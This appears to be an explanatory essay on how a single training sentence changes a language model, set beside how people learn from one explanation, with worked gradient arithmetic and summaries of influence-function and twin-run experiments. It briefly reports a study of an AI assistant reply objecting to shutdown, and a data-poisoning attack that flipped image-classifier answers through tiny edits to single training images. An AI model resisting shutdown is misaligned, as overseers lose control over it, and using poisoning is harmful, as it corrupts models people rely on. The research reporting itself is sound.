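# What One Sentence Can Change in a Large Neural Network, and How People Learn from One Explanation

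## What it means for a sentence to change a network

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It learns to do this from billions of sentences, and it stores what it learns in a long list of numbers called weights. Researchers have recently begun to measure whether any one of those sentences makes a difference to the finished model. Psychologists have spent much longer on the related question of how much people retain after hearing a new word once or an idea explained once.

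The sentence "A morvet is a footbridge that villagers take down every autumn and rebuild every spring" defines an invented word. Saying it to a friend, typing it into a chatbot, and adding it to the text a company uses to train its next model are physically very different events.

Hearing the sentence changes connections between nerve cells in the friend's brain. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly stores a new memory in its own fairly separate group of cells, while the neocortex adjusts its connections gradually. The friend doesn't have to be put into a special learning mode first, but may well forget the sentence within days.

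In the chatbot, the sentence becomes part of the context, which is the text the model receives when it is used. This changes the network's activations, the temporary values it computes from that text. The weights stay the same, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The effect on the answers can still be large. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) asked a small model questions about made-up facts. It got 4 percent right unaided and 91 percent right, under lenient grading, with the relevant fact in the prompt. Using information from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. The effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation, because the new context doesn't include the sentence about the morvet.

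Training does change the network. The training program has the model predict the sentence piece by piece, measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the weights so that the predictions would be slightly better next time. This adjustment remains for everyone who uses that model afterwards, although the program doesn't store a copy of the sentence.

### How training works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Common English words mostly make one token each; "morvet" would probably break into two or three. The network takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The weights determine these figures. Each weight sets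 how strongly one unit in the network influences another. (Strictly, some of the adjustable numbers are biases rather than weights, but people often use the one word for the lot.)

During training, the right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, and the loss measures how far off the model was. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A cross-entropy of zero would mean that the model had given every correct token a probability of 1. Small differences in nats are close to percentage changes in probability, so a loss lower by 0.04 nats per token means roughly 4 percent more probability on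 the right token, such as 0.52 instead of 0.50.

A gradient step adjusts a network's weights once to reduce the loss. For each weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. In the simplest version of the method, it then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by that slope times the learning rate, a number the engineers choose. The learning rate usually rises at the start of training and falls later, so the same sentence can change the weights more or less depending on when it appears. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, saw signs of this while training a model on multiple-choice science questions. On the second pass through the questions, the loss dropped sharply for those first used in training when the learning rate was high, and much less for those first used when it was low.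 This was an informal observation based on a few loss curves, as they acknowledged.

Training programs almost always compute each step from a batch, a large group of texts whose gradients they add together, rather than from a single sentence. The small-scale training runs in *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) used batches of 256 rows, each 1,024 tokens long. A passage of 194 tokens made up 0.074 percent of what the model had to predict in that step, and the training run had more than nine thousand other steps.

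Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The morvet sentence is about 20 tokens long, so it would have been about one part in 750 billion of that text. Fine-tuning comes later, is much shorter, and uses a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers. It changes the network by the same mechanism, but each text makes up a far larger share of the data, which is one reason experiments on single examples often use fine-tuning.

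### Fixed weights, and the exceptions

A released model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change those weights, as Transformer points out. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that current models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, and contrast them with children, who learn by watching, by acting and from what adults tell them.

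A chatbot can seem to remember someone even though its weights haven't changed. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the company's Claude model writes a note during one conversation, and the product inserts that note into the context at the start of the next. Someone who told Claude about morvets on Tuesday might get a sensible answer about them on Thursday from the same weights. If the developer later used Tuesday's conversation to train a new model, that would be a separate event.

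Some research systems are exceptions. In test-time training, a designated part of the network, its "fast weights", keeps changing while the model reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces the idea with a toy network that takes a gradient step after every token. A more practical method, from Feng, Luo and colleagues' *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), updates one existing matrix in each of the network's processing blocks after every chunk of text, and works best with chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens. The method in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) writes a text into fast weights, removes the text from the input, and can restore the old values when the conversation ends. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters examined its own graded mistakes, edited its weights directly without using gradients, and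 became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had not seen. The distinction between typing a sentence to a model and training the model on it is less clear in systems like these, though it remains clear in ordinary chatbots.

### Four tests of a meaningful change

Training on a sentence always changes the network, because every gradient step alters the weights. The useful question is what the network does differently afterwards, and there are four things to check.

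- Retention: does the model predict the sentence better than it did before?
- Reach: can it answer a paraphrase ("What do villagers do with a morvet in October?") and draw a consequence ("Would a morvet get anyone across the river in January?")?
- Selectivity: is its behaviour on unrelated matters the same as before? A model that now brings up morvets when someone asks about the Golden Gate Bridge has failed.
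- Durability: does the change survive later training or, in a person, the passage of time?

Similar measures already exist in knowledge editing, a branch of research that tries to change one chosen fact in a trained model and leave the rest alone. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) recounts that researchers began with three. Reliability is whether the edited model gives the new answer to the question that the edit targeted. Generalizability is whether it also does so when the question is reworded, and locality is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *CaseEdit* (2025) adds a fourth, portability, for reasoning that depends on the new fact. Locality is the same as selectivity, and reach covers both generalizability and portability. Reliability is a stricter requirement than retention, because a sentence can become much more probable without becoming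 the model's answer to any question. None of the four measures covers what remains of an edit after more training.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another, because it can learn to repeat a sentence with little ability to apply it. O'Neill and colleagues showed this using made-up facts, one of which was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. After fine-tuning models on the fact, they asked what Zorvathine does below that temperature, which requires little more than repeating the fact. They also asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that merely restated the melting rule in reply to the second question got credit under lenient grading and none under strict grading. When training repeated the bare statement in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. With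 24 varied examples of the same fact, the difference shrank to 3 or 4 points.

They then wrote twenty facts into a model one after another and tested it on the first nineteen. Models trained on repeated statements answered 1 percent of the questions correctly, while those trained on varied examples answered 46 percent. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still had 69 percent of the original gain in the log probability of the statement itself. The fact had lasted fairly well by the test of retention but vanished by the test of reach, so any claim that a fact lasts needs to specify what lasts.

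The same experiments tie durability to selectivity. When writing fact number twelve wipes out fact number three, fact three has failed to last, and the cause is that the twelfth write disturbed something it had no business with. O'Neill and colleagues separated the two sides by varying how they trained the first fact and how they trained the ten after it. Switching the later facts from repeated statements to varied examples raised correct answers about the first one by about 38 percentage points, whereas changing the training of the first fact itself made no clear difference. How long a sentence lasts in a network may depend less on how it went in than on what came next. (All these models took many gradient steps on each fact, so the numbers don't describe a single exposure.)

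### Why distance is not a fifth test

The list leaves out how far the weights moved, because a network's weights can change a lot without changing its behavior. If each weight is treated as a coordinate, the straight-line distance between the network before and after the change is easy to compute. But the network's internal units have no necessary order. Someone could shuffle them along with their connections and get a list of weights far from the original that gives exactly the same prediction for every text.

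Speck and Shepard show that distance can be misleading. They used twin runs, pairs of training runs that match in everything except one example. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one row of the batch with either a short passage of fluent prose or a string of random keyboard characters. By the end of training, the average distance between an altered run and its twin was 44 percent of the distance between two runs that start from different random weights and read the data in a different order. But the random characters moved the model 234.8 units, about as far as the two prose passages, which moved it 233.4 and 236.9 units.

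They also checked whether the distance meant much for behaviour. They measured the loss barrier, which is how much worse predictions on unseen text become along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. The barrier between the altered run and its twin was only 3 percent of the barrier between two unrelated runs. The comparison is a bit lopsided, since the barrier between unrelated runs is already so high that it has little room to grow, but correcting for shuffled units would make the 44 percent larger and widen the gap.

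Changes over time are an even stronger reason not to use distance as a measure of what a network has learned. Fifty steps after the swap, models that had seen a prose passage predicted it better than models that had not, by about 0.04 nats per token, and their weights had moved about 1.4 units from the twin's. By the end of training, the distance was more than 230 units, and Speck and Shepard could no longer detect any advantage on the passage. The weights presumably kept moving apart because each later step started from a slightly different place and the differences accumulated. These results come from one small model and two prose passages, so they don't establish how large the effects are elsewhere, but the point about shuffled units holds for a network of any size.

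### Labels, facts and concepts

Another source of confusion is that one sentence can teach different kinds of things. "A morvet is a footbridge that villagers take down every autumn and rebuild every spring" gives a label, "morvet", for a certain kind of bridge, and a fact, that villagers take the bridge down in autumn. It may or may not also give someone a concept, if that means being able to sort new cases and reason about them. For example, someone might be asked whether a floating walkway that a town tows into harbour each November is a morvet, or why anyone would build a morvet instead of an ordinary bridge. The sentence doesn't contain either answer, but a person who has seen a river in flood, or full of ice, can make a decent attempt at both.

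Jurafsky and Martin make a similar distinction when they list what models learn from predicting text: knowledge of language, of concepts and of the world. They also give the example of a reader who doesn't know the word "difficult" but has often seen steep hills and decisions described as "hard". That reader can work out what "difficult" means because they already have the idea and only the label is new. Most one-sentence definitions likewise rely on ideas the learner already has. A learner who didn't know about footbridges, villages and seasons would get very little from the morvet sentence. By contrast, someone hearing natural selection explained for the first time has to learn a way of reasoning that they can apply to animals nobody mentioned.

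Researchers have no agreed standard of success even for learning single words. Estimates of a young American adult's vocabulary range from 30,000 to 100,000 words, and Jurafsky and Martin attribute part of that range to different definitions of knowing a word. Many studies of fast mapping, in which a person links a new word to a meaning after one or a few encounters, count it as success when a child picks the right object out of a group, which tests whether the child has learned the label. Knowledge-editing studies mostly test facts, and the liquid nitrogen question tests a consequence of a fact. A child who points to the right toy and a model that gets the vessel question wrong have taken different tests, so their scores can't be compared.

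## What theory says one training step can do

A little calculus gives an estimate of how a gradient step on one text changes a model's predictions on any other text. Call the training text z and the other text z′. The gradient of the loss on z, written ∇L(z), is the list of slopes that a gradient step uses, one for each weight. The estimate takes three lines:

1. A step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z).
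2. When the weights move by a small amount Δ, the loss on z′ changes by about ∇L(z′)·Δ, where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up the products".
3. Putting the first line into the second, the loss on z′ changes by about −η ∇L(z′)·∇L(z).

If a network has only two weights, and the gradient of the loss is (3, −1) on z and (2, 4) on z′, the dot product of the two gradients is 6 − 4 = 2. A training step on z with a learning rate of 0.01 then lowers the loss on z′ by about 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and the loss on z itself by about 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.1.

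The formula predicts retention, at least right after the step. When z′ equals z, the dot product is a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so a small enough step makes the trained sentence more probable (unless its gradient is zero). Reach depends on how well the gradients of the trained sentence and the new text line up. A question about what villagers do with a morvet in October benefits only if the definition changes the weights that matter for the answer, and in the right direction. Selectivity requires the dot products with unrelated texts to be close to zero, and a negative one means the step makes that text less probable. The formula can't predict durability, the fourth test, because every later step adds its own dot product.

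*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the estimated change in loss with the actual change in a network of 240,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. Across training steps and 100 test images, the two had a correlation of 0.978. A network that small is a fairly easy case, but the result shows that the formula can work in a real network.

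### A worked example with two words

Suppose a model must continue "A morvet is a" with one of two tokens, "bridge" or "hat". The network turns the context into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and stores a list of the same length for each token. The dot product of h with a token's list is that token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two tokens, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. If the gap is the score of "bridge" minus the score of "hat", the probability of "bridge" is 1/(1 + e^−gap). A probability of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of −6.9.

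If p is the probability of "bridge", the right answer, the gradient of the loss is (p − 1)h for the "bridge" list and (1 − p)h for the "hat" list. A step therefore adds 0.999ηh to the first list and subtracts the same amount from the second. This raises the gap in the same context by 2 × 0.999 × η|h|², where |h|² is the squared length of the hidden vector. If η|h|² is 2, which is a large step, the gap rises by 4.0 to −2.9, and the probability of "bridge" rises to about 0.052. That is about fifty times its earlier value, but the model would still produce "hat" about 95 times in 100.

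If the same example is in a batch with 255 unrelated examples, averaging divides its contribution by 256, so the gap rises by only 0.016 and the probability goes from 0.00100 to 0.00102. By the same arithmetic, it would take roughly 500 such steps to raise the probability of "bridge" to 50%, assuming nothing in between undid the progress.

The step's effect in another context depends on how much that context's hidden vector overlaps with h. If their dot product is a tenth of |h|², the step raises the gap there by 0.4. This side effect is easiest to see where the model was undecided. If the two words were equally likely in the other context, the probability of "bridge" would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, whereas a probability of 0.001 would rise only to about 0.0015.

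The example also shows where the first-order estimate becomes inaccurate. For the single step, the estimated fall in loss is 3.99 and the actual fall is 3.94. If "bridge" had started at a probability of 0.5, the estimate would have been 1.00 and the actual fall 0.57, because the slope flattens quickly as the prediction improves. With a step ten times as large from that same starting point, the estimated fall would have been 10, even though the total loss was only 0.69.

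In a real network, the step also changes the earlier layers, so h changes too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates a more general formula from Ren and Sutherland, in which the change in log probabilities on another text is −η times the product of three things. One is the prediction error on the trained text, which is 0.999 in the example. Another is a similarity between the two texts, computed from the gradients of their scores with respect to all the weights, which replaces the overlap between hidden vectors. The third converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities. The similarity drifts during training, but *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that when language models are fine-tuned, its pattern stays very stable even though its size changes. If so, a calculation made at the start of fine-tuning is a usable guide to the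 rest of it. An early calculation is much less likely to be a useful guide in pretraining from random weights, because the network is still building the features that make two texts similar.

### A short sentence makes a low-rank change

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector. For a single token, the gradient of such a matrix is the outer product of x and an error signal δ, which measures how the loss would change with each entry of the output. For example, the outer product of (1, 2) and (3, 5, 0) is a matrix with rows (3, 5, 0) and (6, 10, 0). Both rows are multiples of (3, 5, 0), and a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one nonzero row like this has rank one.

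The gradient for a text of n tokens is the sum of n of these tables, so its rank is at most n. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Backward Lens* and check it on 100 short prompts with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. In every layer but the last, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5 percent of the time. In the last layer it was one, because they computed the loss from the final token only. In a matrix of 768 by 3,072, the size used in the smallest GPT-2, the morvet sentence's 20 or so pairs of vectors would determine the change to all 2.4 million weights. Nearly every weight may still change, but the weights can't change independently of one another.

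Because the gradient breaks down into few vectors, researchers can try to interpret them. Katz and colleagues multiplied the vectors by the model's output matrix to see which tokens each one would make more or less likely. When they computed the gradient for training GPT-2 to continue "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the vectors in most layers corresponded to "Paris" or related words such as "Macron". The early layers were harder to interpret.

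They describe the update as "imprint and shift". Each block of the network contains a pair of matrices. The step adds or subtracts copies of the block's current input in the first matrix, so that a similar input will set off a stronger or weaker response next time. It changes the second matrix to shift the output towards the new target word. To test the idea, they edited a model without computing a gradient. They ran the prompt through the model once, recorded the input to one block's second matrix at the last token, and added the outer product of that input and the target word's vector to the matrix. On 1,000 test facts, this edit was about as good as established methods at producing the new answer to the prompt. It was worse at handling paraphrases and leaving other facts unchanged than ROME, an editing method that computes its rank-one change more carefully.

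### What Adam and gradient clipping change

Everything so far assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, as Speck and Shepard did in their twin runs. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Garima and colleagues note that their formula needs adjusting for Adam, and Katz and colleagues note that Adam's rescaling changes the rank of the update.

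Adam differs most from plain descent when it is started afresh to train a model on one sentence. On the first step, the ratio of its two averages reduces to the sign of the gradient, so almost every weight moves by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In the two-word example, the push towards "bridge" would be the same size whether its probability had started at 0.001 or at 0.9. The effect is subtler in the middle of a long run, where weights whose gradients are usually tiny, such as those belonging to a rare token, can move further than plain descent would take them. The sentence's contribution is also spread over several steps. With the usual setting, a tenth of its gradient enters the average at once, and its influence then fades over the following steps.

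Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on clipping to bound the error in the first-order formula. Clipping also shrinks the large steps that a surprising sentence would cause. If it halved the gradient in the single step above, "bridge" would end up at 0.007 instead of 0.052.

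One text in a batch will seldom determine whether the gradient is clipped. When Speck and Shepard swapped one row of 256, the difference between the old and new batch gradients was about 2.2 percent as long as the batch gradient, but the gradient's length changed by only about 0.1 percent. The 2.2 percent is more than one row's 0.4 percent share of the batch because the rows' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, so each row makes up a larger share of what remains.

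### Estimating one example's effect on a finished model

A one-step formula can't say how a finished model depends on the morvet sentence. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, are an attempt to estimate that without training the model again. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into deep learning. Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest possible average loss over n examples. Give one example z a little extra weight ε and let training settle again. The loss on z′ then changes by about

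−ε ∇L(z′)·H⁻¹∇L(z)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Adding one copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/n, and removing it to −1/n.

This is the one-step formula with εH⁻¹ in place of the learning rate, and that change can turn a helpful example into a harmful one. H measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data curves as the weights move, and the weights move less in directions where it curves more. In the two-weight network from earlier, suppose the curvature is 10 in the first weight and 0.1 in the second. Dividing by these values turns the products 6 and −4 into 0.6 and −40, so their sum goes from 2 to −39.4. The example that helped z′ in a single step now harms it in the long run, because almost all the lasting movement is in the second weight.

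A training example has more influence when few others resemble it. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children under ten from the data. For a child whose outcome the model got wrong, those four training cases were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. One example can also matter a great deal when an adversary designs it and the training set is small. Koh and Liang used influence functions to attack an image classifier in which only the top layer was trainable. They targeted 591 test images one at a time and reversed the model's answer on 335 of them, each time by making an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images.

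Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation to H to apply the method to language models with as many as 52 billion weights. Influence on a typical answer was spread over many training passages. The kind of passage with the most influence depended on the size of the model. For a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down, the most influential passages for an 810-million-weight model mostly had phrases in common with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, they included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

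They also found, surprisingly, that a passage had a noticeable influence only when the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. On that evidence, training on "A morvet is a footbridge that villagers take down every autumn" should help a model say what a morvet is, but do almost nothing to help it supply the name when given the description.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

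Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing training examples and retraining. The estimates closely matched the actual changes for a simple linear classifier, and the correlation was 0.86 for a small neural network. Later tests found much weaker agreement. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of each of five image networks. The correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when they retrained from scratch, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when they continued from the trained weights. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Koh and Liang's network had only 2,616 weights and they tested the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence.

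Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to influence functions and retraining measuring different things. Networks have many equally good solutions, so retraining can arrive at a different one. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so much of what retraining measures is the effect of training for longer. The usual influence calculation also includes a term that holds the weights near their old values. Influence functions do estimate well the effect of a local adjustment that starts from the trained model and changes the loss on one example, while keeping the weights and the predictions on the other training data close to what they were. The correlations between the estimates and the results of this adjustment were between 0.81 and 0.99.

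This makes the arithmetic valid but its results somewhat less meaningful. Grosse and colleagues accept the reinterpretation and expect their estimates to miss cases where training builds new circuits or reorganizes what the network has learned. They leave open how well the local adjustment reflects real training. Influence functions are better evidence of which pretraining passages are relevant than of how much any one of them changed the model.

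TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, avoids the Hessian by adding up an example's one-step effects over the course of training. This helps when the data contain duplicates, because deleting one of two copies may change nothing even though the copies together mattered. But TracIn counts only the steps that used the example. If later texts erase what the morvet sentence added, the sentence keeps its full score, and the erasure counts toward the later texts' scores. An example can therefore have a high score but leave no trace in the finished model.

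### Format and content in the gradient

All these methods compare gradients in some way, and researchers have often taken similar gradients as a sign that two examples teach the same skill. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by rewriting questions from five benchmarks, on subjects such as trivia, school mathematics and program code, in seven answer formats. The formats included True or False, a letter from A to D, and a snippet of structured data. They compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both gradients to length one, and corrected the result for noise.

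Similarity was about 0.4 between datasets with the same kind of answer but different subjects, and about zero between datasets with the same subject but different kinds of answer. This ordering held in models from 1 to 13 billion weights and from early in pretraining onwards. It also appeared in LESS, a method that uses gradients to pick fine-tuning data. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS picked examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool.

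By the first-order formula, a step on a trivia question with the answer "B" should therefore help more with a mathematics question that has a letter answer than with trivia in a different format. This suggests limited reach, with two reservations. Kim and colleagues used gradients from the answer tokens alone, which are naturally sensitive to format. They also averaged over all pairs of questions, nearly all of which asked about different things, so the averages can't show whether one fact stated in two ways produces similar gradients.

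### Why a good model may need to memorize rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argued that a well-trained model should not ignore one-off examples as noise, even though one text contributes little to a batch. He defined a learning algorithm as memorizing an example's label if the model gets the label right after training on the example and would probably have got it wrong otherwise. The four children in the hospital data are the sort of case he had in mind.

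His argument starts from the fact that many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning that a few types of case are common and a great many are rare. Among 10,000 training examples, 1,000 might each be the only example of their type. The learner can't tell which of these are flukes and which represent a type that will come up again. If each type makes up about one in 10,000 future cases, a model that fails on all of them loses ten percentage points of accuracy. If they are mostly flukes, it loses almost nothing by ignoring them. So the most accurate learner has to fit its one-off examples when the tail is long, including some that turn out to be useless.

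In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang found that image classifiers had memorized outliers, mislabelled pictures, and training images that significantly improved their accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument for memorization to new combinations of rare features. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets, and memorization does harm when many labels are wrong.

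The argument also concerns what a finished model should have learned, and it sets no limit on how many times the model trains on each example. The image classifier that Garima and colleagues trained went through its 50,000 pictures 270 times. A sentence that appears once in pretraining gets a single step, shared with the rest of its batch, and that may not be enough for the model to memorize it, even if the finished model should.

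## Experiments that add one text to pretraining

Twin runs are the only way to measure exactly what one passage did to a finished model. They take far too much compute for large models, so most researchers rely on estimates such as influence functions. Speck and Shepard could use twin runs because their model was small enough to train fully in just under ten hours. They did 32 full runs.

### One passage in a small model

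The 32 runs combined eight random seeds with four conditions. A seed fixes a run's starting weights and the order in which it reads the data, so four runs with the same seed stay identical until one is changed. At step 200, three of the four received a row of text that the fourth, the twin, did not. The three rows were the same except for a span of 194 tokens. In one run, the span told the story of Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist for the Beatles. In another, it was about Jimmie Nicol, a real drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr in 1964. In the third, it was random keyboard characters. Speck and Shepard checked that the four sets of weights matched bit for bit just before the swap, so any later difference came from that row.

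To find out whether a model had learned the Harrington passage, they compared its predictions on that passage with those of the run that had read about Nicol instead. This cancels out the effects that the new rows had in common. Comparing the model with its twin would have been misleading, because altered runs could differ from their twins even on a passage they had never read. By the end of training, one group differed by 0.052 nats per token on such a passage.

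Fifty steps after the swap, the runs that had read about Harrington predicted his passage better by 0.039 nats per token, and the runs that had read about Nicol predicted his better by 0.044. Both advantages appeared at all eight seeds. Over 194 tokens, 0.039 nats per token adds up to about 7.5 nats, which makes the whole passage roughly 1,900 times more probable. The models were still nowhere near being able to recite it, since even the finished models had a loss of about 3.2 nats per token on ordinary text. Speck and Shepard did not ask the models any questions about Harrington, so the experiment tests retention but not reach.

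At the last step, the advantage was 0.0095 nats for the Harrington passage and −0.0093 nats for the Nicol passage. Neither was reliably different from zero.

### How much the missing effect rules out

Failing to detect an effect is weak evidence against it if the experiment would probably have missed it. Speck and Shepard therefore report the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect their design had an 80 percent chance of detecting. At the last step, this minimum was 0.025 nats for the Harrington passage and 0.079 nats for the Nicol passage.

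The early advantage on the Harrington passage was 0.039 nats, about 1.6 times the minimum for that passage, so they would almost certainly have detected it if all of it had lasted. The early advantage on the Nicol passage was 0.044 nats, only a little over half the minimum for that passage, so even if all of it had lasted, the chance of detecting it was roughly one in three.

The paper's figures also imply 95 percent confidence intervals for the gain remaining at the end, of about −0.009 to 0.027 nats for Harrington and −0.067 to 0.048 nats for Nicol. The Harrington interval excludes the full gain but includes as much as 70 percent of it. The Nicol interval includes the full gain. So the evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that the passage was learned and then lost, comes mostly from the result for Harrington, an invented pianist.

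Speck and Shepard also added the passage scores after registering their experiment. The comparison they registered before training was whether the invented and real passages would leave the models with different loss barriers from their twins. They detected no difference, as the measured value of 0.0068 nats was below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032. They first described this as a comparison of false and true statements, and later as one of unfamiliar and familiar subjects, because Nicol's full name appears four times in the training text and Harrington's never does. With only one pair of passages, they couldn't separate the two explanations.

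An advantage in all eight seeds is unlikely to be due to chance, even in an unplanned analysis. It is less clear how far the result generalises, because the experiment used one model size, one collection of 2.5 billion tokens, one pair of passages and one moment in training. That moment was also unusual because the learning rate peaked at step 200, so the passage caused about as large an update as it could have, but the effect could then fade over the remaining 98 percent of training.

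### Why a large displacement is not learning

The growing distance between an altered run and its twin had little to do with the passage. Fifty steps after the swap, when the models were measurably better at predicting the passage, that distance was only 0.4 percent of the distance between two runs with different seeds. It reached 41 percent by the middle of training and 44.1 percent by the end.

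The drift also showed in the training loss, which Speck and Shepard recorded at every step. The gap in loss between an altered run and its twin shrank for about ten steps, grew more than a hundredfold by around step 300, and then slowly declined without returning to its low point. The curves looked much the same for the two prose passages and the random characters.

Swapping the one text sent training along a different path, as almost any small change would, so keyboard noise moved the weights as far as a biography did.

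The loss barrier helps explain why such a large displacement had so little effect. It averaged 0.15 nats between an altered run and its twin, compared with 4.93 between runs with different seeds, which gives the 3.0 percent mentioned earlier. The altered model and its twin had ended up in different parts of the same low-loss region.

This matters in practice for unlearning, which means removing the effect of particular training texts from a model. Speck and Shepard point out that if researchers check the removal by measuring how far the weights have moved, irrelevant changes affect the measurement as readily as relevant ones.

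### Made-up facts in larger models

An earlier experiment used much larger models and tested more of what they had learned. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion weights. OLMo's developers had published partly trained versions of the models along with the training text in its original order, so the researchers could resume training partway through with new material mixed in.

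The language model GPT-4 wrote the new material, 120 descriptions of things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister named Zorgon. In training, 40 descriptions appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical form, and 40 appeared ten times in different wording, with 100 steps between appearances. Each description took up the start of one row in a batch of 2,048.

After every training step, Chang and colleagues measured the log probability of a short phrase that completed a sentence. Some sentences came straight from the description, such as one saying that Mars underwent political reform under "Zorgon's leadership", and these measured retention. Paraphrases measured whether learning extended beyond the exact wording. The hardest sentences tested this further, because they could be completed only by combining several statements from the description.

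Each exposure produced a visible rise on all three kinds of sentence, followed by a decline. The rise took several steps to peak because the optimizer averages recent gradients. It was largest for the original sentences, smaller for the paraphrases, and smallest where the model had to combine statements. The effect of a single exposure therefore extends a little beyond the exact wording. The first exposure to a description tended to have the largest effect.

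The 7-billion-weight model gained more from each exposure to a new fact than the smaller one did. A version that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on about 170 billion, even though it had read about nine times as much.

Identical copies raised the probabilities more than reworded ones at first, but those gains faded faster. A thousand steps after the last exposure, the probabilities were about the same for both methods. Rewording also nearly eliminated the gap between the original sentences and the paraphrases.

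These are all changes in probability. Chang and colleagues didn't test whether the models would produce the facts when asked, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

### Forgetting and batch size

To study forgetting, Chang and colleagues tracked the share of the peak gain that remained, which they called retainability. Between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak, it fell by about

a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

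where a is a constant that describes how fast the model forgets. For the original sentences, after ten identical exposures, a was 0.25 in the 7-billion-weight model partway through pretraining. The model therefore lost about a quarter of its peak gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Sentences that required combining statements had gained less, but they also faded more slowly, with a at 0.20.

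The line that Chang and colleagues fitted describes a logarithmic decline, although they call it a power law. A power law never reaches zero, but their line does, so they could extend it to estimate when the gain would disappear completely. They got about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. They infer that this interval is a "learnability threshold": if a fact comes up less often, the model loses each gain before the next one arrives and never learns the fact, however long training goes on.

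One appearance every 105 billion tokens is about 140 appearances in a run of 15 trillion tokens. I wouldn't rely much on that number, because Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, and the trend could easily change over the next 23,000. They also warn that the true threshold probably differs between kinds of facts.

They then reduced the batch from 2,048 rows to 128. This made each description's share of its batch sixteen times larger, and each exposure generally had a larger immediate effect. But the model also forgot faster. The constant a rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and the estimated time to complete loss fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Much of that fall is because each step covered a sixteenth as much text; measured in steps, the time fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. Large batches seem to help partly because the model processes more text per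 update, and each update might overwrite something.

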